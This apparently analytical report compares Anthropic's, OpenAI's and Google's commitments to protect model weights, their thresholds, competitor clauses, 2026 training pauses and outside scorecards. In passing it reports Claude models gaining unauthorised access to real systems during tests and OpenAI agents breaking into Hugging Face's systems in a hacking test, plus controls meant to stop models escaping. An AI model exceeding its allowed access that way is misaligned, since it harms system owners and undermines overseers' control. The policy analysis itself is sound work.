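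### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic has mainly replaced the old requirements with disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, the report gives the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place (including security) and the risk that remains. Anthropic must describe the remaining risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also say whether it believes a model has crossed one of the thresholds and, where relevant, whether its safeguards match the industry recommendation.

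Anthropic therefore must publish any gap between its security and SL4, but it does not have to close it. It must also track and report any later departure from the safeguards it has described.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, as they approved safeguards before. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now explicitly approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous. Under the old policy, the two executives mostly just had to inform those bodies. In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the Trust request an outside review of a report and veto the choice of reviewers.

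The reports have already produced disclosures that embarrassed the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. rud.is (2026), a security blog, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The failure concerned misuse, not theft, but it began in the month that Anthropic declared its ASL-3 protections active. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding it. A company can sincerely believe that it meets a standard and be wrong for eleven months, and such mistakes are probably more likely with security controls, which outsiders can't test by typing questions into a chatbot.

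The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from models acting against their instructions in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at low but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models, as rud.is notes. It also rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry for these last two threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses model weight security in an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI.

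Security sometimes conflicts with disclosure. Anthropic first promised to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance, so hundreds or thousands of people could object if the public version left out something important. In July 2026, version 3.4 reduced this to a guarantee of at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely as its workforce grew. That is a good reason, and RAND recommends this sort of compartmentalisation, but it leaves fewer people able to tell whether the public version gives an accurate picture.

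### The security goals and how Anthropic graded them

The Roadmap goals are not binding. Anthropic calls them public goals, and says it will openly grade its progress against them and try not to weaken them just because it has missed them. It keeps the old versions online in *Previous goals*, so readers can follow what happened to each. As of 19 October 2026, the security-related goals stood as follows.

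| Goal | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; Anthropic chose two |
| Prototype of research under extreme security: list the components needed and estimate cost and time | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without much work on physical security |
| Prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the genuine weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
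| Central records of AI development, which AI systems search for theft, sabotage and suspicious insiders | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Under way; expanded to cover data centres and computing platforms |

The second goal bears most directly on whether security against state attackers is practical. Anthropic wanted to build a small imitation of its research systems under extreme protection, with isolated networks and a few controlled connections to the outside, and measure how much this slowed people's work. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the first phase by four and a half months because it had moved the staff to its broader list of improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the meantime. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next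 one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

In October, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype, listed the controls it would need and begun putting some of them into production. Most of the effort had gone into running real work in the prototype to see how much it would reduce productivity. Anthropic said it had done little on the physical controls in the original plan. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon, a more hopeful position than in May.

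Anthropic seems to have graded itself fairly. It moved the deadline for a reason other than simple failure, recorded the change and disclosed what it left out. But its update gives no figure for lost productivity, which is the result outsiders most need. That figure would go a long way towards showing whether protection against states is as burdensome for a single company as Anthropic assumed in its February rewrite.

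The third goal addresses tampering, which earlier tiers hardly mentioned. A skilled attacker might alter the weights without stealing them, so that the company's own model served someone else's purposes. Anthropic's prototype checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all the text its models exchange internally, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

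In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. But its largest security goal, hardening its systems generally against theft or corruption of its models, is not due until July 2027, and even then Anthropic aims to complete only a strong majority of the planned measures. If the earlier date proves right, the company could have the kind of model that states most want to steal for several months before it finishes that work.

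### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic's decision that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research now triggers the recommendation of SL4, the commitments to delay that depend on competitors and, if the company redacts a report heavily, a compulsory outside review. Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February.

Version 3.0 kept the old measure of dramatic acceleration, two years of AI progress in one year. Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. The two differ greatly because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't usually double the pace of progress.

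In the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The alternative test is a doubling of the overall rate of progress that plausibly owes a lot to AI doing the research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

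In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity in the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and overall progress is no faster than normal.

That is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but a poor trigger for protection against theft. A rival government that stole the model would get the full benefit of its research ability. If that government had plenty of chips but too few good researchers, the model might speed up its work much more than Anthropic's. The danger from theft depends on what the model can do for the thief, so a slowdown in Anthropic's supply of chips does not reduce it.

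Version 3.3, in May 2026, also changed the threshold for novel weapons, defining it by whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now consider only that one. A model might, for example, greatly speed up the work of a team that already has those experts.

Version 3.0 dropped the lower research threshold, which required ASL-3 security for a model that could do the job of a junior researcher. Greenblatt had argued that such a model needed ASL-4 security. That level of capability now has no security requirement of its own, though in practice Anthropic's strongest models get ASL-3 protection because of the weapons threshold. Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

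### A delay in November 2026

Nine months after arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, Anthropic paused part of its work alone, largely for security. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed AI legislation and described steps the company had already taken by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the passage about the pause. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment (reliably acting as their developers intend) and security. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the new model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

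Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, though Anthropic had had a difficult summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discussed cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and it admitted "a failure of operational security". Better protection of the weights would not by itself have prevented these incidents, because they did not involve anyone stealing the weights.

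Johnson reports that Amodei described other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had put off releasing some new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It would also experiment with waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to help train their successors.

Anthropic judged that its security was not good enough for its next model and delayed pretraining until it improved, which is similar to what the old policy might have required. The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic gave up the promise so that security would never slow it down again. It also weakens the collective-action argument a little. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay with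 no guarantee that anyone would follow.

Anthropic could answer that one company can absorb a six-week delay but not the years that protection against states might take. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His estimate of the gap between developers also suggests that Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would require it to delay under its own appendix, so most delays will be voluntary, like the six-week one.

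A voluntary delay is harder for outsiders to check. Under the 2025 policy, they at least knew which attackers the security had to stop before training could continue. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei described the new standard only as higher than the one the company had at the time. Anthropic set that standard and will also decide whether it has met it. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

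## What do other developers promise, and when may they relax it?

Anthropic's two main rivals, OpenAI and Google, also promise stronger security for more dangerous models, and both reserve the right to relax those promises if other developers' security is weak. OpenAI lists security practices but doesn't name the attackers they should stop. Google uses RAND's security levels, but only as recommendations. The comparison below leaves out Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, so it doesn't represent the whole industry.

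### The promises side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises certain security controls for High models during development as well as at release.

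Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has three thresholds for misuse (weapons, hacking and manipulating people) and two for AI research. Google recommends a security level for each.

| Developer and tier | What the model can do | Attackers named | Standard cited | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 protections | Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, industrial spies and most other non-state groups; states only if they don't single out Anthropic | No RAND level for itself; recommends about SL4 to the industry for some greater dangers | Basic insiders only |
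| OpenAI, High | Help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, automate cyberattacks, or serve every researcher as a skilled assistant | "External and internal adversaries" | ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST 800-53, FedRAMP | Covered, but not defined |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help experts create new biological threats, attack many well-defended systems unaided, or fully automate AI research | Malicious people inside or outside the company | None; OpenAI left the controls to be specified later | Covered, but not defined |
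| Google, misuse | Cause additional harm on a severe scale through weapons, hacking or manipulation | Well-resourced non-state groups | "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with additions | Covered |
| Google, faster AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Those in RAND's SL3 | SL3 | Covered through SL3 |
| Google, automated AI research | Do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Those in RAND's SL4 | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Covered through SL4 |

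OpenAI's "external and internal adversaries" could be anyone from a bored teenager to a foreign intelligence service, and OpenAI sets no standard for how well its defences should hold against any of them. The standards it cites are general ones for companies that handle sensitive data. (FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.)

OpenAI's list of practices is more concrete. For High models, the company requires several layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits, which it promises to summarise publicly. OpenAI introduces the appendix containing this list as illustrative, but then writes "We will require the following practices", so it isn't entirely clear how binding the list is.

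As written, OpenAI's framework covers more insiders than Anthropic's because it excludes nobody. Under it, a researcher with full access to the weights who decides to steal them is an internal adversary. But OpenAI promises to follow certain practices, not to achieve particular results, so a successful theft by that researcher would not necessarily show that the company had broken its framework. Greenblatt could object to Anthropic's footnote in May 2025 only because Anthropic had already made a fairly definite promise about its employees.

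In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It describes encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve access to them, screening staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and limiting outgoing connections. OpenAI doesn't tie these measures to a capability threshold. The new document cites no RAND level and has no clause about competitors, but the older framework, which has one, remains in use.

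### Why Google stops short of SL3 for misuse

RAND designed SL3 to withstand crime syndicates and insiders. Google's Security Level 2+ is meant to "address risks from" much the same people, which is a weaker goal. Google says the "plus" may include measures such as a dedicated team for insider risks, background checks, simulated attacks by well-resourced hackers, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its sample measures.

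Google argues that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be capable of an SL3-level attack. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it left states out of ASL-3. Greenblatt's objection applies here too, because someone might steal the model for money and the copy could later reach people who want weapons.

For hacking, Google concedes that states might want to steal the model. It still recommends only Level 2+, because defenders could use AI to respond and because stronger security would impose "costs to innovation". This argument depends on defenders acting quickly. A large software company with an equally good model may find and fix flaws faster than a thief can exploit them. A hospital with old equipment probably can't patch its systems that quickly, even after someone else has written the fix.

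Google is unusually open about cost. Its reasoning mentions costs to innovation for four of its five thresholds, all except the one for weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 changelog didn't mention cost.

Google also discusses insider misuse, where employees use a model's dangerous abilities for themselves. It concludes that ordinary background checks and access restrictions are enough for now at the misuse thresholds. For theft, however, Level 2+ calls for extra measures against insiders.

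### How fast is too fast?

All three companies regard a model that can automate AI research as one of the most important to protect, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. A model can reach it by enabling a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step would otherwise have taken about 20. A model can also reach the threshold by being a research agent better than human scientists, which could happen sooner.

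OpenAI's High threshold applies to weaker models. A model reaches it if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then applies the same list of security measures that it uses for weapons and hacking. Anthropic dropped its own lower research threshold in February 2026, so OpenAI's framework is more cautious in this respect.

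That depends on how capable OpenAI thinks its models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released that September, scored 78 percent on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI judged that Astra was still below the High level for self-improvement, but the model had strong protections because of its other abilities.

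A model crosses Google's lower research threshold only once Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has in fact sped up substantially. A thief would presumably want the model before then. Google sets earlier alert thresholds, which prompt a plan for the next level, but SL3 is not the recommended minimum until the speed-up has happened. Google argues that the speed-up would come from many models built into the company's ways of working, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. That is fair, but another leading developer would already have most of the surrounding system.

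For a model that can replace a whole research team, Google recommends SL4, one level below what METR specifies in its template. In one table, Google writes that theft of such a model "could be catastrophic" and that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

### Google may match its competitors

Google's framework makes security a condition for continuing to develop a model and for releasing it, but makes filters against misuse a condition only for release. The security rule is therefore the one that could halt research, and Google has given itself several ways to satisfy it.

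The simplest way for a model to pass under Google's framework is to reach the recommended security level. A model also passes if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says this might be so if, for example, its existing measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". Because this is only an example, Google could also find its security adequate on other grounds. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights to everyone outweigh the risks.

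Google recommends SL4 security for a model that can replace a research team. Suppose three developers each have such a model and SL3 security. If all three used Google's wording, each could stay at SL3 indefinitely, because it would match the other two. If one dropped to SL2, the others could probably do the same. Any level that everyone shares is acceptable under this rule, however low, though the rule does discourage a company from falling behind the rest.

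The example is also ambiguous about which competitors count. It could mean that Google must match the security of every similar model, including the best-protected one, or only that of the worst-protected. Google says elsewhere that it may adjust its recommended levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This suggests the more lenient reading, at least where the models' capabilities are the same.

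Google argues, much as Anthropic did when defending its 2026 rewrite, that one company's extra security does little for the world if thieves can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Google writes that its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. This argument doesn't justify letting Google rely only on its own assessment of its competitors.

Google also does not promise to tell the public when it relies on any of these exceptions. It "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model that has crossed a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that Google has deemed adequately protected because others are no better protected might not meet that description.

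### OpenAI must stay ahead of them

OpenAI's clause is stricter. It applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
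- It must acknowledge publicly that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI wrote the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". In the example of the three developers with SL3, none could use this clause to settle at the others' level. Each would have to do at least slightly better than the rival it cited, so two that cited each other could not both comply. Under Google's rule, by contrast, developers could all stay at any level they shared.

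OpenAI must also confirm that a competitor has passed a threshold before using the clause, whereas Anthropic's 2025 escape clause applied even when a competitor was about to pass one.

The clause is harder to apply to theft than to misuse. Anyone can test a rival's filters by trying to get dangerous answers from its chatbot. OpenAI could confirm that a rival's weights are poorly protected only by seeing inside the rival's network or after the rival suffered a leak. Proving that its own protection was still better would mean disclosing details that help thieves. Read honestly, the clause is therefore almost unusable for weight security, with the large exception of models whose weights are public.

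It is not entirely clear whether the clause covers security. It allows OpenAI to adjust "safeguards", which OpenAI defines in the next section of the framework as including both "safety and security controls". But OpenAI's list of thresholds mentions safeguards and security controls separately. Reading the clause to include security seems more natural, because the definition comes so soon after it, though OpenAI could remove the doubt with a one-word edit.

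OpenAI can also take account of competitors less formally. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This requires no rigorous confirmation or public announcement. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival's model is already dangerous, without anyone invoking the formal clause. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse.

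### If the weights are public

If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a promise to prevent their theft can protect the model only before release. The promise can also cover anything the developer keeps back, such as a larger model or a version without safety training. OpenAI's 2026 document accordingly refers to protecting "unreleased" weights, as the White House commitments did in 2023.

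For these developers, the decision to publish a model's weights matters more than server security. Google may set aside its recommended security level because of the expected benefits of an open release, but it gives no method for weighing those benefits against the risks. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change that may call for a new assessment. It also sensibly recommends testing such a model with fine-tuning, since users who have the weights can retrain it.

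Open releases may also let companies that keep their weights secret lower their security. Suppose a competitor publishes a model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI can easily confirm that the competitor's weights have no protection, and almost any security would be "more protective" than none. The remaining condition is that lowering security must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the public model is as capable as OpenAI's, a stolen copy of OpenAI's adds little danger, so lower security may be justified.

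But the two models may differ in capability even though both are High. The published one might barely cross the threshold while OpenAI's comes close to Critical, in which case a thief would gain a good deal by stealing OpenAI's. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should catch this case, as should Google's requirement that the models not be "meaningfully different". However, at both companies, the people who want to release the next model would judge the difference.

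### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In its trial framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model whose risk was high or critical before safeguards, to prevent its theft. The framework barred further development of models whose risk was still critical after safeguards.

OpenAI's version of 15 April 2025 replaced "appropriately tailored" with the list of practices, which made the promise more specific, but it also required security for fewer abilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research, where no security standard applies automatically. It argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. For nuclear weapons, it pointed to the difficulty of obtaining the materials and to the classified knowledge involved, which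 nobody can study properly outside a classified setting. Google, by contrast, still recommends Level 2+ for a model with dangerous manipulation abilities.

The changelog lists the clause about competitors as a clarification of OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. None of the twelve entries is devoted to security. OpenAI gave general reasons for the rewrite as a whole. It said that more capable models would need more planning, that it was releasing models more often, and that it had learned from experience.

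In the announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. The critique's strongest concern about the thresholds was cybersecurity, which was later the first area in which a model became Critical.

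OpenAI released o3, which its new framework named as an example of a covered model, the day after publishing that framework. Anthropic's gap was eight days. The shorter gap reflects less badly on OpenAI than it might, because OpenAI stated at the time that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards, so the security tier it was rewriting did not yet apply to any of them. By June 2025, though, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the tier was close to applying.

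Google has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest raised the recommended security for all three misuse thresholds to Level 2+, to protect against non-state attackers and insiders. Anthropic's change of May 2025 went in the opposite direction. Google did not link its change to a particular model, and its changelog describes only the latest version, giving just the dates of the other three.

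An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher level but found the new governance section thin. In that section, a single paragraph, Google assigns responsibility to "all levels of the organization" without naming anyone who decides whether security is adequate. Unnamed people therefore decide when to apply the exception for security that Google "otherwise" finds adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic at least identify the executives who decide.

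### When OpenAI reached its own limit

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also began rebuilding its research systems so that a single compromised task could not reach the internet. OpenAI said this work had come at "great cost and delays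 to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored.

Meanwhile, tests of Astra were going unexpectedly well. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It began adding controls, including stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting to move to the new systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

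OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then Astra had built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, without help from the experts supervising it, and had adapted the attack to the browser's official release in another 12 hours.

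OpenAI stopped much of its work but continued some Astra training under the stricter controls, so it is debatable whether it kept its promise to halt. A strict reader could argue that all development should have stopped on 7 August, since OpenAI has treated other models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI could answer that the promise took effect only when it formally rated Astra Critical, on 1 September, and that it had its controls by then. It could also argue that the halt lasted only until it had "specified" the controls, and that it had listed them on the first day. The wording supports either reading, though the framework separately requires that the safeguards actually reduce the risk during development.

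It is harder to tell how well the new measures protect the weights from thieves. In its system card, OpenAI mentions encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Much of the other work was meant to keep the model from escaping or attacking anyone on its own initiative. Some of those controls also hinder thieves, since it is harder to copy a large file out through a research system that can't connect freely to the internet. But OpenAI didn't say which attackers the protections should withstand, so outsiders can't compare them with SL3 or SL4.

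The episode is relevant to Anthropic's argument that stopping alone isn't viable for one company. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay without any guarantee that its competitors would do the same, three months before Anthropic delayed its own training. It justified the release of Astra by its own safeguards and did not point to weaker ones elsewhere. However, OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and its delay was short compared with the time it might take to build protection against states. The episode is therefore good evidence that a pause of a few weeks is viable for a leading company, but weak evidence about whether a year-long pause would be.

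### Do vaguer promises last longer?

Among these three companies, the vaguer promises have changed less often. Anthropic is the most precise about which attackers its promises cover, Google relies on RAND's levels with exceptions, and OpenAI names no attackers. Up to July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy eight times in 34 months, or about once every four months. Google had revised its framework three times in 26 months, or about once every nine months. OpenAI had replaced its framework once in 31 months, though it had also added the separate legal document.

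This is to be expected, because a company has to rewrite a precise promise when it can no longer keep it or no longer wants to, but it can change what it does under a vague promise without editing the text. In August 2026, OpenAI announced new controls that strengthened the protection of its weights, without changing the list of practices in its framework. It could presumably have relaxed some of those controls just as easily. Someone comparing versions of the framework would have noticed neither change.

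But three companies are a very small sample, and counting versions is a crude measure. Many of Anthropic's revisions dealt with tests and reports rather than security. The companies also began at different times, have different lawyers and publish documents in different ways. Google's latest revision made a fairly specific recommendation stricter, so a revision doesn't necessarily weaken a commitment. OpenAI's most definite promise, to halt at Critical, lasted unchanged for 16 months because no model came near that level, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept the promise under pressure.

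A company's security can also change while the text of its framework stays the same. Finding out whether companies with vague promises protect their weights better or worse would require knowing how well each company protected them at several points in time. For example, outside testers could report each year whether a team with RAND's SL3 budget had reached the weights. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework includes a promise to publish such a result.

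## How do outside evaluators judge compliance?

Outside evaluators rarely get to test how well a developer protects its model weights, so they mostly judge the documents that developers publish. They can work out fairly precisely what a company has promised, but it is much harder to tell whether it keeps its promises. The best-known scorecards mostly measure how much a company discloses or how well it writes its policy.

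### What there is to read

An evaluator usually starts with the policy, which lists the safeguards and sometimes the attackers they should stop. Developers also publish a system card with each major model. These cards mostly report the model's test results and give little space to weight security, as in OpenAI's card for Astra. Anthropic published a longer report on its controls when it activated ASL-3, but the Safeguards Report that its executives were supposed to base their decision on was internal.

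Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to describing what a company actually does. Each one must describe the security measures in place and discuss how effective they are. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to go ahead with a model in such a structured way. But Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal compliance, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. Most of the interesting details about the security of model weights would fall under at least one of these.

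Some of this secrecy protects the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned controls that included decoys, such as fake model weights, to expose intruders. Announcing that decoys exist does little harm and may even help, since a thief can't be sure the stolen file is real, but revealing which files are fake would make them useless. Anthropic therefore described its plans only at a high level.

### A score for disclosure

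Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping the voluntary commitments first made in 2023. Seven companies made them initially, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

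Three of the questions on weight security were whether the company had published evidence of cybersecurity practices for its weights, of a programme to detect insider threats, and of restricting access to staff who need it. The average score was 17 percent, the lowest for any commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points. The average implies that Amazon and Google earned one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

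The average across all 30 questions was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but only Anthropic earned the point for an insider programme.

Several of the zeros reveal little about whether a company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues note that some of the companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights barely applies to them. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. A company could also have scored zero while fully keeping its promise to the White House, which was to protect its weights and didn't require it to describe how.

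The scoring is also crude. A developer earns the insider point for having any programme against insider threats, so Anthropic could have kept its point by running one even after May 2025, when it excluded employees with access to the weights from its security standard.

### A score for the text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies solely on their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Any of the companies could have scored 54 percent by using the best existing passage for each criterion.

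Security scores varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored 74 percent for its description of protective measures, which ran nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero. Anthropic had listed detailed measures for ASL-2 but only broad outcomes for ASL-3, a change it made in October 2024 to gain flexibility.

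Stelling and colleagues gave each company a separate grade for how clearly it stated the strength of security it needed at each level of capability. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Google and Meta each scored 75 percent, in Google's case because it tied its thresholds to RAND's security levels. OpenAI scored lowest, at 10 percent, because it never stated what security would be sufficient.

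A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another:

| Company | Published evidence of weight security, to end of 2024 | Clarity of security goals in its framework | Detail of security measures in its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | Below 50% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 10% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 75% | 10% |

The first column comes from the White House study and the other two from SaferAI's. Meta looks far more serious about security than OpenAI in the middle column, but the first column gives the opposite impression. Neither column shows which company's weights are harder to steal.

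SaferAI's method is better suited to catching changes in wording. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In September 2025, Google replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing away from their commitments. They contrasted this with Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its reasons for version 3.0, which came out too late for them to grade.

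### A score for almost everything

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

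Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

The experts harshly criticised companies' failure to keep their commitments. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The institute also criticised OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, the same as in winter 2025, before it withdrew its promise to protect against state attackers.

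Protection against the theft of model weights probably counts for little in the index's overall score. That score averages six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The treatment of risk is one of four indicators in that area, and protection against theft is one of that indicator's three parts. If the experts counted everything equally, protection against theft would make up one seventy-second of the total (6 × 4 × 3 = 72). Raising a company's security from an F to an A would then add less than 0.06 points, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38 points. The experts chose their own weightings within each area, so the real share is unknown.

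The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looked instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose, but a company could measure its model's hacking ability carefully and still keep the model on a badly protected server. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful.

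### How to read a zero

None of these scorecards measured what companies do in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that guards its model weights well but writes little about it can therefore score too low, while one that writes good commitments but does not follow through can score too high. They cite xAI, which committed to share its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model and its tests).

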